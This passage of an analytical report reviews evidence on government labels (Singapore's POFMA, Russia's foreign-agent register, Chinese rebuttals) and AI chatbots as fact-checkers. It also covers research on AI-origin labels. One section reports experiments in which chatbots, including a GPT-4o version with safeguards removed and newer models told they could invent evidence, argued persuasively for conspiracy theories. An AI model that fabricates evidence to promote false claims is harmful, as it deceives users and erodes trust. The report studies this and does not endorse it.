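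The reaction to a similar body also favours Hardtke. Congress created the Foreign Malign Influence Center in 2022 to coordinate the intelligence agencies' work against foreign influence on elections. It had a less alarming name than the board and a narrower, foreign remit. Even so, Republicans argued that its work suppressed conservatives' free speech, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*. A better launch might therefore not have protected the board from the same objection. But this is evidence only of what politicians thought of the center, which many voters had probably never heard of.

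### US federal work by 2026

The second Trump administration dismantled much of this work in 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi shut down the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the Department of Homeland Security placed on leave at least seven CISA employees who worked on foreign disinformation, according to a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, then scaled back the Foreign Malign Influence Center and moved its work to other parts of her office. Her office said the change was meant to help remove duplication and end the politicisation of intelligence. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *What Just Happened* calls the center the last federal body dedicated to tracking interference by foreign states.

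Some work continued before the 2026 midterms. Gabbard chose two officials to coordinate the intelligence agencies' monitoring of election threats, and ODNI said it would follow the existing rules for notifying people of foreign interference. But CISA had lost about 1,000 employees, more than a third of its workforce, to budget cuts, and it had reduced its help to state and local election officials. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked how a warning would reach those officials if the agencies found a threat.

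In January, CNN (2026) suggested that the midterms might show how foreign adversaries respond when the US government does less to oppose them in public. But comparing 2024 with 2026 would provide little evidence of how official warnings affect belief or trust, because the party in power had changed and a midterm campaign differs from a presidential one. Other labellers, such as university researchers, also remained active.

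### Singapore's correction law

Singapore's government has labelled online statements as false since October 2019 under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA). A minister who considers a statement false and harmful to the public interest can have the POFMA Office send the publisher a correction direction. The publisher must then add a notice linking to the government's version but can leave the original text up and unedited, according to the POFMA Office's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2025).

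If a publisher doesn't comply, usually within a day, the government can order the social media platform to attach the notice. In its first such notice, quoted by Campaign Asia, Facebook said it was legally required to tell users that "the Singapore government says this post has false information". Facebook made clear that the judgement was the government's. Readers who didn't follow the link had little to go on except their opinion of the government.

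Under Singapore's online falsehoods law, Pofma, an outlet that publishes three different false statements within six months can become a Declared Online Location, which must display a warning and can't earn money from its pages. If it refuses to display the warning, the government can make platforms block it in Singapore. Goh (2024), in *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed*, reports that the Straits Times counted 163 orders by June 2024, including 113 correction directions. COVID-19 was the most common subject, with 44 orders. But the law also covers falsehoods that reduce public confidence in the government, so ministers often judge claims about their own government. During the 2020 election campaign, senior civil servants took over the ministers' power to issue directions and issued 20.

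A publisher who disagrees must first ask the minister to cancel the direction, and can go to the High Court if the minister refuses. By June 2024, publishers had asked ministers to cancel 14 directions, and ministers had agreed once. Publishers took eight of the other 13 cases to court. The courts dismissed six of these appeals, one publisher withdrew, and the opposition Singapore Democratic Party won in part, after which the government issued a new direction.

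These results are weak evidence that the labels are accurate. The Court of Appeal has ruled that the publisher must prove a statement true, so a direction against a true statement can stand if the publisher lacks proof. Most publishers never appealed, and while some may have accepted that they were wrong, others may have preferred adding a notice to paying for a court case. The opposition Workers' Party wants courts to approve directions on their substance, and says more people would see that as fair.

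### Scholars' objections to an order

The one direction that a minister cancelled had gone to East Asia Forum, an academic publication based in Australia, over an article by a scholar at the National University of Singapore. The minister cancelled it after the author had the article removed and apologised publicly, so the cancellation wasn't an admission that the label was wrong.

In a second case, on January 22, 2025, Singapore's government ordered East Asia Forum to add a correction notice to an article about the country's new prime minister by Michael Barr of Flinders University. The government said the article contained falsehoods about the use of public resources, the conduct of prosecutors and the rules for ministers. East Asia Forum published the notice with its own reply, in which it said that three of the four claims in the order attributed words to Barr that he had not written.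 It addressed the fourth by adding the word "publicly" to a passage on ministers' financial interests.

The Malaysia and Singapore Society of Australia (2025) supported the government's right to reply but warned against using the law to suppress academic debate. It noted that at least two experts had reviewed the article anonymously before publication. If East Asia Forum was right, the government had corrected claims that Barr didn't make. In that case, the label could have been wrongly applied even if the government's facts were accurate, and readers would have had to compare the article with the correction to find out.

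Academics had worried about this before POFMA passed, and the government had assured them it would not target them. Alton Chua of Nanyang Technological University told the Straits Times in 2024 that the government had used the law in a measured way. He added that it was hard to tell whether the government had spared academics or they were censoring themselves.

### A correction in print

On March 23, 2026, Singapore's government ordered The Online Citizen, an alternative news site, to publish a correction in the Straits Times, the country's main English-language newspaper. The information and law ministries defended the order in a joint statement (MDDI, 2026). They said the site had continued to publish falsehoods despite receiving 24 correction directions in six years and twice becoming a Declared Online Location. The site had challenged three directions in court and lost each time. The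 ministries argued that falsehoods also spread offline and can influence people who never saw the original post.

In April a member of parliament asked why a notice on the site's own pages was not enough. MDDI replied that a printed notice would make the facts available beyond the online audience. The printed notice may also have introduced the claim to many newspaper readers for the first time, and the ministry gave no evidence that it helped them.

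Labels and penalties have not stopped the government's most persistent critics. The owners of The Online Citizen set up alternative pages, and in June the ministry moved to label two more websites, according to CNA's *2 websites set up by The Online Citizen to bypass POFMA restrictions* (2026). In October the activist Kokila Annamalai went on trial for allegedly disobeying a correction direction, the first such trial. She had responded to the direction with an article titled "I Defy", as CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026) reports. Such conflicts let critics publicly dispute the government's right to label them, though they don't show how many Singaporeans agree.

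### What Singaporeans think of the labels

The government credits POFMA with helping to maintain trust in public institutions. The best survey evidence comes from *How Effective is POFMA in Battling Online Falsehoods?* (2024), by researchers at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. In 2023 they collected 1,004 responses about ten real cases. In every case, more than 80% of respondents believed the government's clarification rather than the original post. Over half thought the law effectively prevented falsehoods from spreading, and slightly more than a third thought it stopped people from creating them.

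The survey had no group that saw the posts without clarifications, so it is unclear how many people the clarifications persuaded and how many would have rejected the posts anyway. The survey also didn't measure whether seeing a correction changed people's trust in the government. In an earlier survey on the 2020 election, only 39% of about 2,000 people were confident that regulations like POFMA had reduced false information online.

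An experiment in Singapore suggests that people's reported trust in the government is an unreliable guide to how they respond to its labels. In *Fact Checking Chatbot* (Lim, 2024), 527 residents saw 16 headlines with "true" or "false" labels from the government, news outlets, an AI system or an unnamed source. Half of the labels were wrong. People who reported high trust in the government tended to follow the labels less when they came from the government. They may have expected its labels to be nearly perfect and reacted more strongly to obvious mistakes, or they may have overstated their trust. The experiment didn't use POFMA notices, and no published experiment seems to measure how real notices affect trust in the government.

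*Is this pofma?* (2020) examined messages in a Singaporean COVID-19 Telegram group and found 63 that used the law's name in new ways, including as a verb and as a word for misinformation. Some people evidently associated the law with false claims. But people also joke about being careful not to "kena Pofma" (get hit with an order), which suggests that they see the law as a punishment too.

Selective use could gradually weaken the labels. Carol Soon of Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies notes that falsehoods are common online but that the government usually acts against prominent politicians and activists because of their influence. By June 2024, three recipients, including The Online Citizen and the opposition party leader Kenneth Jeyaretnam, accounted for 60 of the 163 orders. A reader who already believes one of these critics may lose a little trust in the government with each new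 label, while someone who trusts the government will take the same labels as proof that the critic is unreliable.

The implied truth effect is a risk with POFMA too. Eugene Tan, a law professor at Singapore Management University, warns that some people may assume a statement without a POFMA notice is probably not false. An order takes 6.25 days on average, although many come within a day, so some false claims could gain credibility this way before they are labelled.

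### Russia's register of "foreign agents"

Russia's register of "foreign agents" officially labels people and organisations as hostile sources, whereas POFMA notices address particular claims. The Levada Center's *Media-Foreign Agents* reports a survey of 1,636 Russian adults in October 2021, after the government had listed Meduza and TV Rain, two independent news outlets. Only 34% had heard about the listings. Awareness was highest among people who followed Telegram channels (58%) and lowest among those who relied mainly on television (30%).

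Two-thirds of respondents were indifferent to the listing. Among those who already knew about it, 34% approved and 42% disapproved. People had also become more suspicious of the law.

| What people who knew of the law thought it was for | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting Russia from the West's negative influence | 56% | 43% |
| Putting pressure on independent organisations | 26% | 48% |

In these years the government put more organisations on the register, including the Levada Center itself, so people had more cases to judge the law by. Some may have concluded that the register was a political weapon. But the people who had heard of the law in 2021 weren't all the same people as in 2016, which may explain part of the change.

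A later survey by VCIOM, a state-owned pollster, gives a very different impression. VCIOM telephoned 1,600 adults in October 2025, according to TASS's *More than 40% of Russians view foreign agents as enemies, traitors* (2025). Three-quarters knew of the law, and 41% of all respondents associated "foreign agent" with an enemy and traitor. Among those who knew of the law, 65% called the label "rather necessary", up from 54% in 2022. Support ranged from 53% among people born between 1992 and 2000 to 76% among those born between 1948 and 1967.

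Growing awareness can't explain most of that rise. In 2022, 70% of Russians knew of the law, and 54% of those who knew of it supported the label. If everyone who learned of the law afterwards had supported the label, support among those who knew would have reached only 57%, so some people who already knew of the law must have changed their answers.

They may not have changed their minds, however. Russia was at war by then, and it could seem dangerous to criticise a measure against supposed enemies to a stranger on the telephone. Many opponents of the government had also left the country, so surveys no longer reached them. The two surveys don't form a trend either, because Levada interviewed people in their homes about two news outlets, while VCIOM asked by telephone about the label in general. The foreign agents that VCIOM's respondents named were mostly entertainers, and the most common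 answer was the comedian Maxim Galkin, at 28%.

Neither pollster tested whether the label makes people doubt what a listed outlet reports. That would require showing some Russians a Meduza story with the label and others the same story without it. Many Americans overlooked Twitter's small tags for state media, but the Russian label is harder to miss. For example, TASS repeats it after the name of every foreign agent in its report on the survey.

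### An official rebuttal on Chinese social media

*Wedging and Chilling*, by Siyuan Gao and Kaiping Zhang of Tsinghua University, examines people's behaviour through their posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, rather than asking for their opinions. In March 2019, claims about unsafe food at a school in Chengdu caused an online protest. On March 17, a local investigation team announced that the claims were false. Gao and Zhang collected 52,587 posts and comments from that week and kept 26,948 after removing duplicates, unreadable text and posts where it was unclear whether the author had seen the announcement.

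They then looked for a sudden change in posts at 11 a.m., when many accounts began to report the announcement. If nothing else changed sharply at that moment, any sudden change in posts would be an effect of the rebuttal. A machine-learning model scored each post out of four, with one point for each way it spread information, such as adding a hashtag or mentioning another account. The average score fell by 0.062. That was almost half, so a typical post had done little to spread the story even before the rebuttal. The fall was clear only among users whom the researchers classed as dissidents. Political attitudes and judgements about the facts did not clearly change.

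The researchers think dissidents became afraid to share once the government had made its position known and others seemed to accept it. As evidence, they cite their finding that the dissidents' posts differed more from the average post after the rebuttal. But they measured this difference from the wording of the posts, so they can't tell what the dissidents thought other people believed.

The finding that beliefs didn't change is also open to doubt. The researchers scored a post's factual judgement as 1 if it agreed with the government's actions and −1 if it criticised the government or public institutions. If the rebuttal convinced a parent that the food was safe but the parent was still angry with the school, they could score −1 both before and after it, and the study would miss the change in belief.

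The posts people were commenting on also changed at 11 a.m. All the popular posts after that time contained the rebuttal, so later commenters were replying to news that officials had rejected the story. They had less reason to call for attention than people replying to the original accusation, whether or not they felt afraid. Censorship also complicates the findings. The researchers collected posts as they appeared, which limits the effect of later deletions, but they couldn't collect anything that Weibo blocked in advance. A similar protest in which officials stayed silent would have made a useful comparison.

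Over time, rebuttals may also make the word "rumour" less damaging. China Media Project's *The Vicious Cycle of Rumor in China* (2023) argues that the Communist Party openly treats online information as rumour simply because no official body or party-led outlet has released it. People who understand the word this way learn from the label only that the information is unofficial, and those who suspect concealment may take the label as a sign that the information is true. China Media Project concludes that the policy has made the public value rumours more, but it offers no survey showing how many people do.

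### Reactions to the labeller's power

Participants in the experiments read a correction and said what they believed. They had no reason to ask who had authorised the labeller to judge, whether anyone could overrule its decision, or what would happen to people who ignored the correction. Outside the experiments, much of the reaction was about these questions. Americans objected to a board before it had issued any messages. Annamalai challenged the government's right to make her carry its correction, and East Asia Forum complied but published its disagreement alongside the correction.

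This helps to explain how Republicans could accept facts from CISA while their party attacked federal work on disinformation. People can believe a correction and still object to a government body having the power to issue it. In an experiment that measures belief in the claim, such a correction will count as a success. Even a question about trust may miss the objection if it covers only the labeller's honesty and competence.

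A government's power can also change what people do without changing what they think. If Gao and Zhang are right, the Chengdu rebuttal reduced sharing because dissidents saw what the government would not tolerate. Surveys would not reveal this effect, because participants who answer privately don't risk punishment. Nor does a fall in sharing prove that officials have persuaded anyone.

Researchers could study part of this by showing all participants the same correction but varying what they are told about its origin. Some would read that a minister had ordered the publisher to add it, some that a court had approved it first, and some that the publisher had added it voluntarily. If trust in the government fell only in the first group, that would support the Workers' Party's proposal for court approval. Participants would need to see several corrections of the same outlet, because readers of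 The Online Citizen have had 25 occasions to decide whether the site or the government is at fault.

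## AI systems that judge claims

Singapore's government can force a platform to carry its corrections, but platforms have been handing their own fact-checking over to users and chatbots. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would stop working with independent fact-checkers and have users write notes on misleading posts instead. It introduced these Community Notes in the United States, and in September 2026 began testing them in 16 Latin American countries. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, wants it to keep professional fact-checkers as well. Loupia reports in *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (2026) that during the test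 the public can't see the notes and the fact-checkers keep working.

A note appears publicly only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Such agreement should matter to distrustful readers, as the Republican committee's statement should have in Bucks County. But it is rare. Meta has 1.4 million contributors in the United States and about 50,000 notes, or 0.036 per contributor, as Mündges calculates in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (2026). Notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked, according to Mantzarlis's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026).

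### What people ask Grok

On X, anyone can tag Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, under a post and get a public answer without waiting for contributors to agree. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025, the bot's first three months on the platform. About 18% of the requests asked whether something was true, and another 37% asked for information, such as who was in a picture. Four in five requests were replies in an existing conversation. Politics was the most common topic, at 38%, and more than half of the requests were in languages other than English.

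Grok typically replied in under three minutes, while a public note, if one came at all, typically appeared 21 hours after the post. People asked Grok about 69,157 different posts, and only 4.9% of these received even a draft note. But the typical Grok reply got 44 views and no likes, so few people saw it apart from the person who asked. About 77% of users in the data asked only once, which probably overstates the true share, because Bobek and colleagues had only a sample of Grok's replies and would have missed some repeat requests.

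A chatbot's answer, unlike a warning label, mainly reaches people who asked for it, and those who distrust one chatbot can ask another. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted almost 1.7 million English-language posts asking Grok or Perplexity, a rival chatbot on X, for fact-checks between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity.

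When both bots judged the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so at least one was wrong. On a sample of 100 posts that professionals had checked, Grok's ratings matched the professionals' 54.5% of the time. Human fact-checkers matched one another only 64% of the time, which makes Grok's result less alarming. Versions of Grok that developers access directly did about as well as the humans, so the underlying model could do better than the public bot on X.

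Neither study of X shows whether people believed the answers. To learn that, researchers have to compare people's beliefs with and without a chatbot's verdict.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

The best-known early experiment is DeVerna, Yan and colleagues' *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024). It tested ChatGPT 3.5, which could not search the web and is now long out of date. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and asked some participants whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would share it. One group saw no fact-checks, one saw human fact-checks, one saw ChatGPT's, and one could click a button to see ChatGPT's.

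ChatGPT identified most of the false headlines but few of the true ones. It labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and the other two as uncertain. Of the 20 true headlines, it labelled three as true, four as false and 13 as uncertain.

Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points among people who had to see them, though that change could be due to chance. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 13 points, which is the tainted truth effect with an AI as the labeller. Belief in false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9 points. These last two figures come from only four and two headlines respectively, so other headlines might have given quite different results.

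Of the 15 headlines this chatbot was unsure about, 13 were true, so a reader who knew its record would have been right to increase their belief in all 15. The participants didn't know its record, and their belief in the 13 true headlines did not clearly rise, so they probably weren't reasoning this way. A designer can't assume that users will read an "unsure" verdict as neutral, or that they will all read it the same way.

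The human fact-checks helped mainly by confirming true headlines. Belief in those rose by almost 16 points, while belief in false headlines hardly changed. But fact-checkers seldom confirm claims. Only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those by Snopes, another fact-checking site, rate a claim true or mostly true, according to figures cited in *Fact-check?* (2026). A chatbot answers whatever people ask it, so an accurate one could confirm many true claims that fact-checkers never check.

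More recent chatbots can do this. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking bots from GPT-5.1 with web search. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to express a left-leaning outlook, and the other was its right-leaning equivalent. Each bot had to begin with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite at least three sources, including a fact-checking site if possible.

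The 705 American participants each rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of them true, on a five-point scale. They then questioned a bot about each headline and rated the headline again. In the first experiment, 412 people used each of the two bots for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one bot to use for all eight. The bots correctly judged 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 91% of true ones, and the left-leaning bot was slightly more accurate.

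| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, used both bots | Change in trust, chose a bot | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 | 0.47 and 0.54 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 | 0.37 and 0.41 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 | 0.37 and 0.42 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 | 0.19 and 0.14 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 | Not given |
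| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 | Not given |

The effect size here is the absolute value of Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random rating from after the conversation is higher than a random rating from before it, minus the chance that it is lower. A value of 0 means that neither set of ratings tends to be higher, and 1 means that the two sets don't overlap.

An incorrect "false" verdict swayed people at least as much as a correct one. An incorrect "true" verdict swayed them only about half as much as a correct one in the first experiment and a quarter as much in the second. An "unverifiable" verdict usually lowered trust whether the headline was true or false, though the drop was not always statistically significant.

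The experiment had no group that rated the headlines twice without a bot, so some of the change in ratings could be drift, which also occurred in the studies of backfire. But drift can't explain why trust in true headlines rose by almost a point after one verdict and fell by almost a point after another.

He and colleagues offer several reasons why their bots helped people when ChatGPT 3.5 had not, including web search, newer headlines and live conversation. Accuracy alone might explain much of the difference, even if readers responded to verdicts in the same way in both experiments. If people had responded to ChatGPT 3.5's verdicts as they did to those of the bots in the first experiment, trust in true headlines would have fallen by about 0.46 points on average with 15% of them confirmed, 20% called false and 65% left unsure. It would have risen by 0.74 with 90% confirmed and 10% called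 false.

Even 90% may be too high for a claim that is only hours old. The false headlines in the experiment came from fact-checking sites, so the bots could often find an article with the answer. In June 2025, when X was full of AI-generated footage and recycled images of the war between Israel and Iran, Grok had trouble checking claims about the war, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Good evidence seems to matter more than conversational skill. Fifteen language models struggled to check more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact but did better with selected evidence, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

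### Politically opposed chatbots

Most participants recognised the bots' political leanings, but these had little effect on trust. Trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the bot shared the participant's political leaning, but He and colleagues call this effect negligible (0.11). The only clear exception they found involved true headlines that were politically distant from the participant. Confirmation from a bot that also seemed distant raised trust in these headlines less than confirmation from a bot that seemed closer to the middle (0.27).

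This exception makes sense if people consider motives, but another result does not. A conservative might expect a left-leaning bot to confirm a headline that flatters Democrats whether or not it is true, so he learns little from the confirmation. He should then also discount the bot when it rejects a headline that flatters Republicans, but the experiment did not find this. The bots' citations may have persuaded people regardless of motive, as the European Commission's explanations seem to have done.

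A chatbot's famous name may affect how people respond to it more than its political slant does. Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which chatbots' fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew the checks came from Grok. Perplexity's name had no such effect. The bots that He and colleagues built had no history, owner or public feuds for participants to react to, so their results may apply better to unfamiliar chatbots than to ones that politicians argue about.

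### AI compared with other labellers

*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* provides the clearest sign that AI might reach people who distrust other labellers. In May 2023, Horne showed 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter eight posts, half of them false. The false posts carried either no label or a warning attributed to fact-checkers, other users, the platform or an AI tool. All four warnings reduced trust in the false posts. The AI warning reduced it most, but its lead over the others was small and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

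The differences between labels were larger among people with little trust in news organisations. For them, the AI label had an effect of 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the fact-checkers' label and 0.20 for the label from other users. The platform's label had no clear effect. Among people who trusted news organisations more, the AI label worked no better than the other labels. People who distrust the news may see fact-checkers as journalists too, and so distrust them in a way they don't distrust an AI tool.

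Republicans may see AI in a similar way. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025), 1,450 Republicans used a simulated social media feed with posts that endorsed real statements by President Trump. AI labels reduced reactions, comments and reposts on false posts more reliably than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no dependable effect. But the overall benefit was modest. Labels of all kinds together reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5% to 55.7%.

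These results conflict with some earlier ones. Hegemann mentions a 2020 study in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. The Americans surveyed for *Journalistic interventions matter* expected fact-checkers' labels to work better than an algorithm's. People may have changed their minds about AI once they began using chatbots. They may also be poor judges of which labels will persuade them, which could explain the conflict because the survey asked what people expected, while Horne's experiment measured how people responded.

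In 2018, researchers showed 1,198 Americans a mock Twitter page with a false claim about a vaccine. Some saw a label under the claim from an algorithm, a news outlet, a fact-checker, a university or a health institution such as the CDC. The Communication Initiative's *Effects of Fact-Checking Social Media Vaccine Misinformation on Attitudes toward Vaccines* reports that labels improved attitudes to vaccines, most of all among people prone to conspiracy theories. Participants rated health institutions and universities as more expert than the other labellers, and this perceived expertise indirectly improved their attitudes further. The experiment predates the pandemic and modern chatbots, so the CDC and AI might get different ratings today.

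Like Martel and Rand, Horne put warnings only on false posts, so the AI tool got its good results among distrustful people before any mistakes could damage its reputation.

### Prebunks and conspiracy theories

Chatbots can prebunk rumours as well as judge claims. Just before the 2024 presidential election, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tested prebunks written by GPT-4o on 5,432 registered American voters (*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, 2026). Nine in ten talked with a chatbot, and the rest read an article containing the same information. Part of the material came from CISA, whose own prebunks Carey and colleagues had tested. A placebo group got AI-written material on subjects such as planning how to vote. Everyone then read two real articles that spread rumours, such as the claim that thousands of non-citizens had voted in Nevada.

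The prebunks lowered agreement with these rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with the placebo. About a week after the election, the difference was still 0.20 points. The effect was in the same direction for Democrats, independents and Republicans, although Republicans' agreement started at about 7 and Democrats' at 2.5. The prebunks also raised confidence in the national election by 0.16 points at first, but the later difference could have been due to chance. By then, Republicans had become much more confident because their candidate had won.

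The prebunks also lowered agreement with rumours they hadn't mentioned, by 0.48 points. Linegar and colleagues take this as a sign of broader resistance to election misinformation. But this measure included no true claims about problems in elections, so participants may have become more doubtful of any such claim. The experiment also doesn't show whether readers trust an AI author more than a human one, because AI wrote all the material. The articles reduced belief in rumours about as much as the chatbot did, so conversation may add little to a well-written text, though few participants read the articles.

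Chatbots can also persuade people of false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue either for it or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version of GPT-4o moved people about as far in both directions.

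Trust in AI rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot debunked a claim, and by 0.52 points after it misled people. Journalists, too, earn less trust for correcting a claim than for confirming one. Nobody in the experiment talked with the chatbot about an unrelated subject, so part of the rise may have come from simply using it. Still, there was no sign that debunking reduced trust in the AI.

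The chatbot was much less harmful when instructed to use only accurate information. Under this instruction, its arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 4.6 points, while its arguments against one still lowered belief by 11 points. Some of the remaining harm came from true statements that the chatbot selected or arranged misleadingly, which checking each claim separately would miss.

In a later experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it despite instructions to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a capable model that mostly won't follow such instructions, but users can't tell from a chatbot's fluency whether they are talking to one.

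People were more careful about what they would say publicly. After a chatbot argued against a theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After a chatbot argued for it, that proportion rose by at most about 9 points, depending on the model, and no rise was clearly more than chance. Concern for reputation may explain the difference, as it may with fact-checkers' labels.

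### Distrust of the AI or belief in its errors

An accurate chatbot does less good if people distrust it. To measure this effect, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, asked 2,144 Americans for their views on economic questions. ChatGPT then tried to talk each participant out of one view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control works. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Those who got the strongest version of this message also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

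Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. The warning therefore weakened the effect but did not reverse it. The warned participants wrote more and argued more, so they hadn't stopped listening. They also reported slightly less trust in AI chatbots in general. The warning seemed to work about equally well on Democrats and Republicans.

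Wrong verdicts can move people in the wrong direction, which is worse than a weakened correction. In the first experiment by He and colleagues, a correct verdict on a true headline raised trust by 0.93 points and a wrong one lowered it by 0.96, a difference of 1.89 points. A rough calculation can compare the effects of errors and distrust by assuming that distrust weakens every verdict, right or wrong, by 28% and that the bot never answers "unverifiable".

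| Share of true headlines the bot calls false | Average loss from errors | Further loss if every user distrusts the bot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 11% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.15 |

If everybody distrusts the bot, its errors become a larger problem than distrust once it gets about 11% of true headlines wrong, or about 4% if only a third of users distrust it. Distrust adds less harm as the bot gets worse, because it also protects people from the bot's mistakes. If the bot were wrong about more than half of true headlines, users would be better off distrusting it.

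The calculation combines two experiments with different topics and scales, so the exact thresholds don't mean much. But the chatbots that He and colleagues tested gave wrong or inconclusive verdicts on 9% to 20% of true headlines, and most people don't read a warning about bias before they ask a chatbot something. On this evidence, belief in chatbots' errors is currently a greater danger than distrust of them. Distrust would become the greater danger if chatbots were more accurate, especially if politicians persuade many more people that they are biased.

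The two dangers also affect different people. Costello and colleagues found that chatbots had a larger effect, in both directions, on people who trusted AI, so those people gain most from a correct answer and lose most from a wrong one. People who distrust AI benefit less from correct answers and may never ask a chatbot at all. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the bots gave highly consistent verdicts when different people asked about the same headline, so a mistaken verdict would reach almost everyone who asked.

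The conspiracy experiments partly test whether finding out about an error turns the first problem into the second, as an exposed false denial did in China. After a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation then corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started, so people were willing to believe an AI minutes after learning that an AI had deceived them.

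The participants did have the researchers' word that the second conversation was honest, an assurance that users on X don't get. The experiment also didn't test whether participants would believe the next chatbot they consulted on their own. A user who gets a wrong verdict usually isn't told about the error, and so has no reason to trust the chatbot less. Asking a second chatbot would reveal some errors, since Grok and Perplexity flatly contradicted each other on about one post in seven, but it wouldn't show which chatbot was wrong.

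## Labels saying that content was made by AI

An "AI-generated" label tells people how a text or image was made, but unlike a chatbot that calls a claim false, it doesn't judge accuracy. The labelled content may illustrate a true story or a false one. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a literature review, therefore separates labels about origin from warnings about accuracy. Lawmakers hope that origin labels will also protect people from false information. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, note that the European Union requires platforms and AI companies to disclose AI-made content partly to protect elections from disinformation.

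Readers still have some reason to treat the label as a judgment that a claim is false. Like a hostile-source label, it is evidence of falsehood if false posts are more likely than true ones to carry it. If honest news outlets start using AI illustrations as often as hoaxers do, the label should no longer make readers more doubtful.

### Origin labels and harm labels

Platforms can also label content as potentially misleading, whatever tool produced it. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared these labels with labels saying that content was made by AI, in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading.

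In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label on the image lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a "manipulated" label by 0.27, and a "false" label by 0.23. The difference between the "false" and "AI-generated" labels could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and "could mislead people" lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

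The labels differed more in their effect on behaviour. In both experiments, the plain AI label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. In the first experiment, the other three labels all made people less willing to share the post. Concern for reputation may again explain this difference, since people can share an AI picture as a joke.

Participants also rated how much their label helped them tell whether the content was true. In the second experiment, they rated the plain AI label as more helpful than the label warning that the image could mislead. They were evidently using information about the image's origin to judge whether the content was true. Those judgments were correct here because every image was misleading, so the experiments can't show how people respond to an AI label on a true post.

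### AI labels on news and policy articles

In the first of two experiments in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true. Each headline had a human-written version and a ChatGPT version, and the researchers labeled some of the human-written ones as AI-generated. The AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a "false" label. The AI label lowered ratings whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it.

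Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human ones, so poor writing doesn't explain their distrust of the labeled articles. A second experiment told some people what "AI-generated" meant. The label caused no distrust when they learned that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. It did cause distrust when they learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or when they got no explanation. People seem to assume full automation unless told otherwise, so a platform could avoid much of the unwarranted doubt by describing what the AI did.

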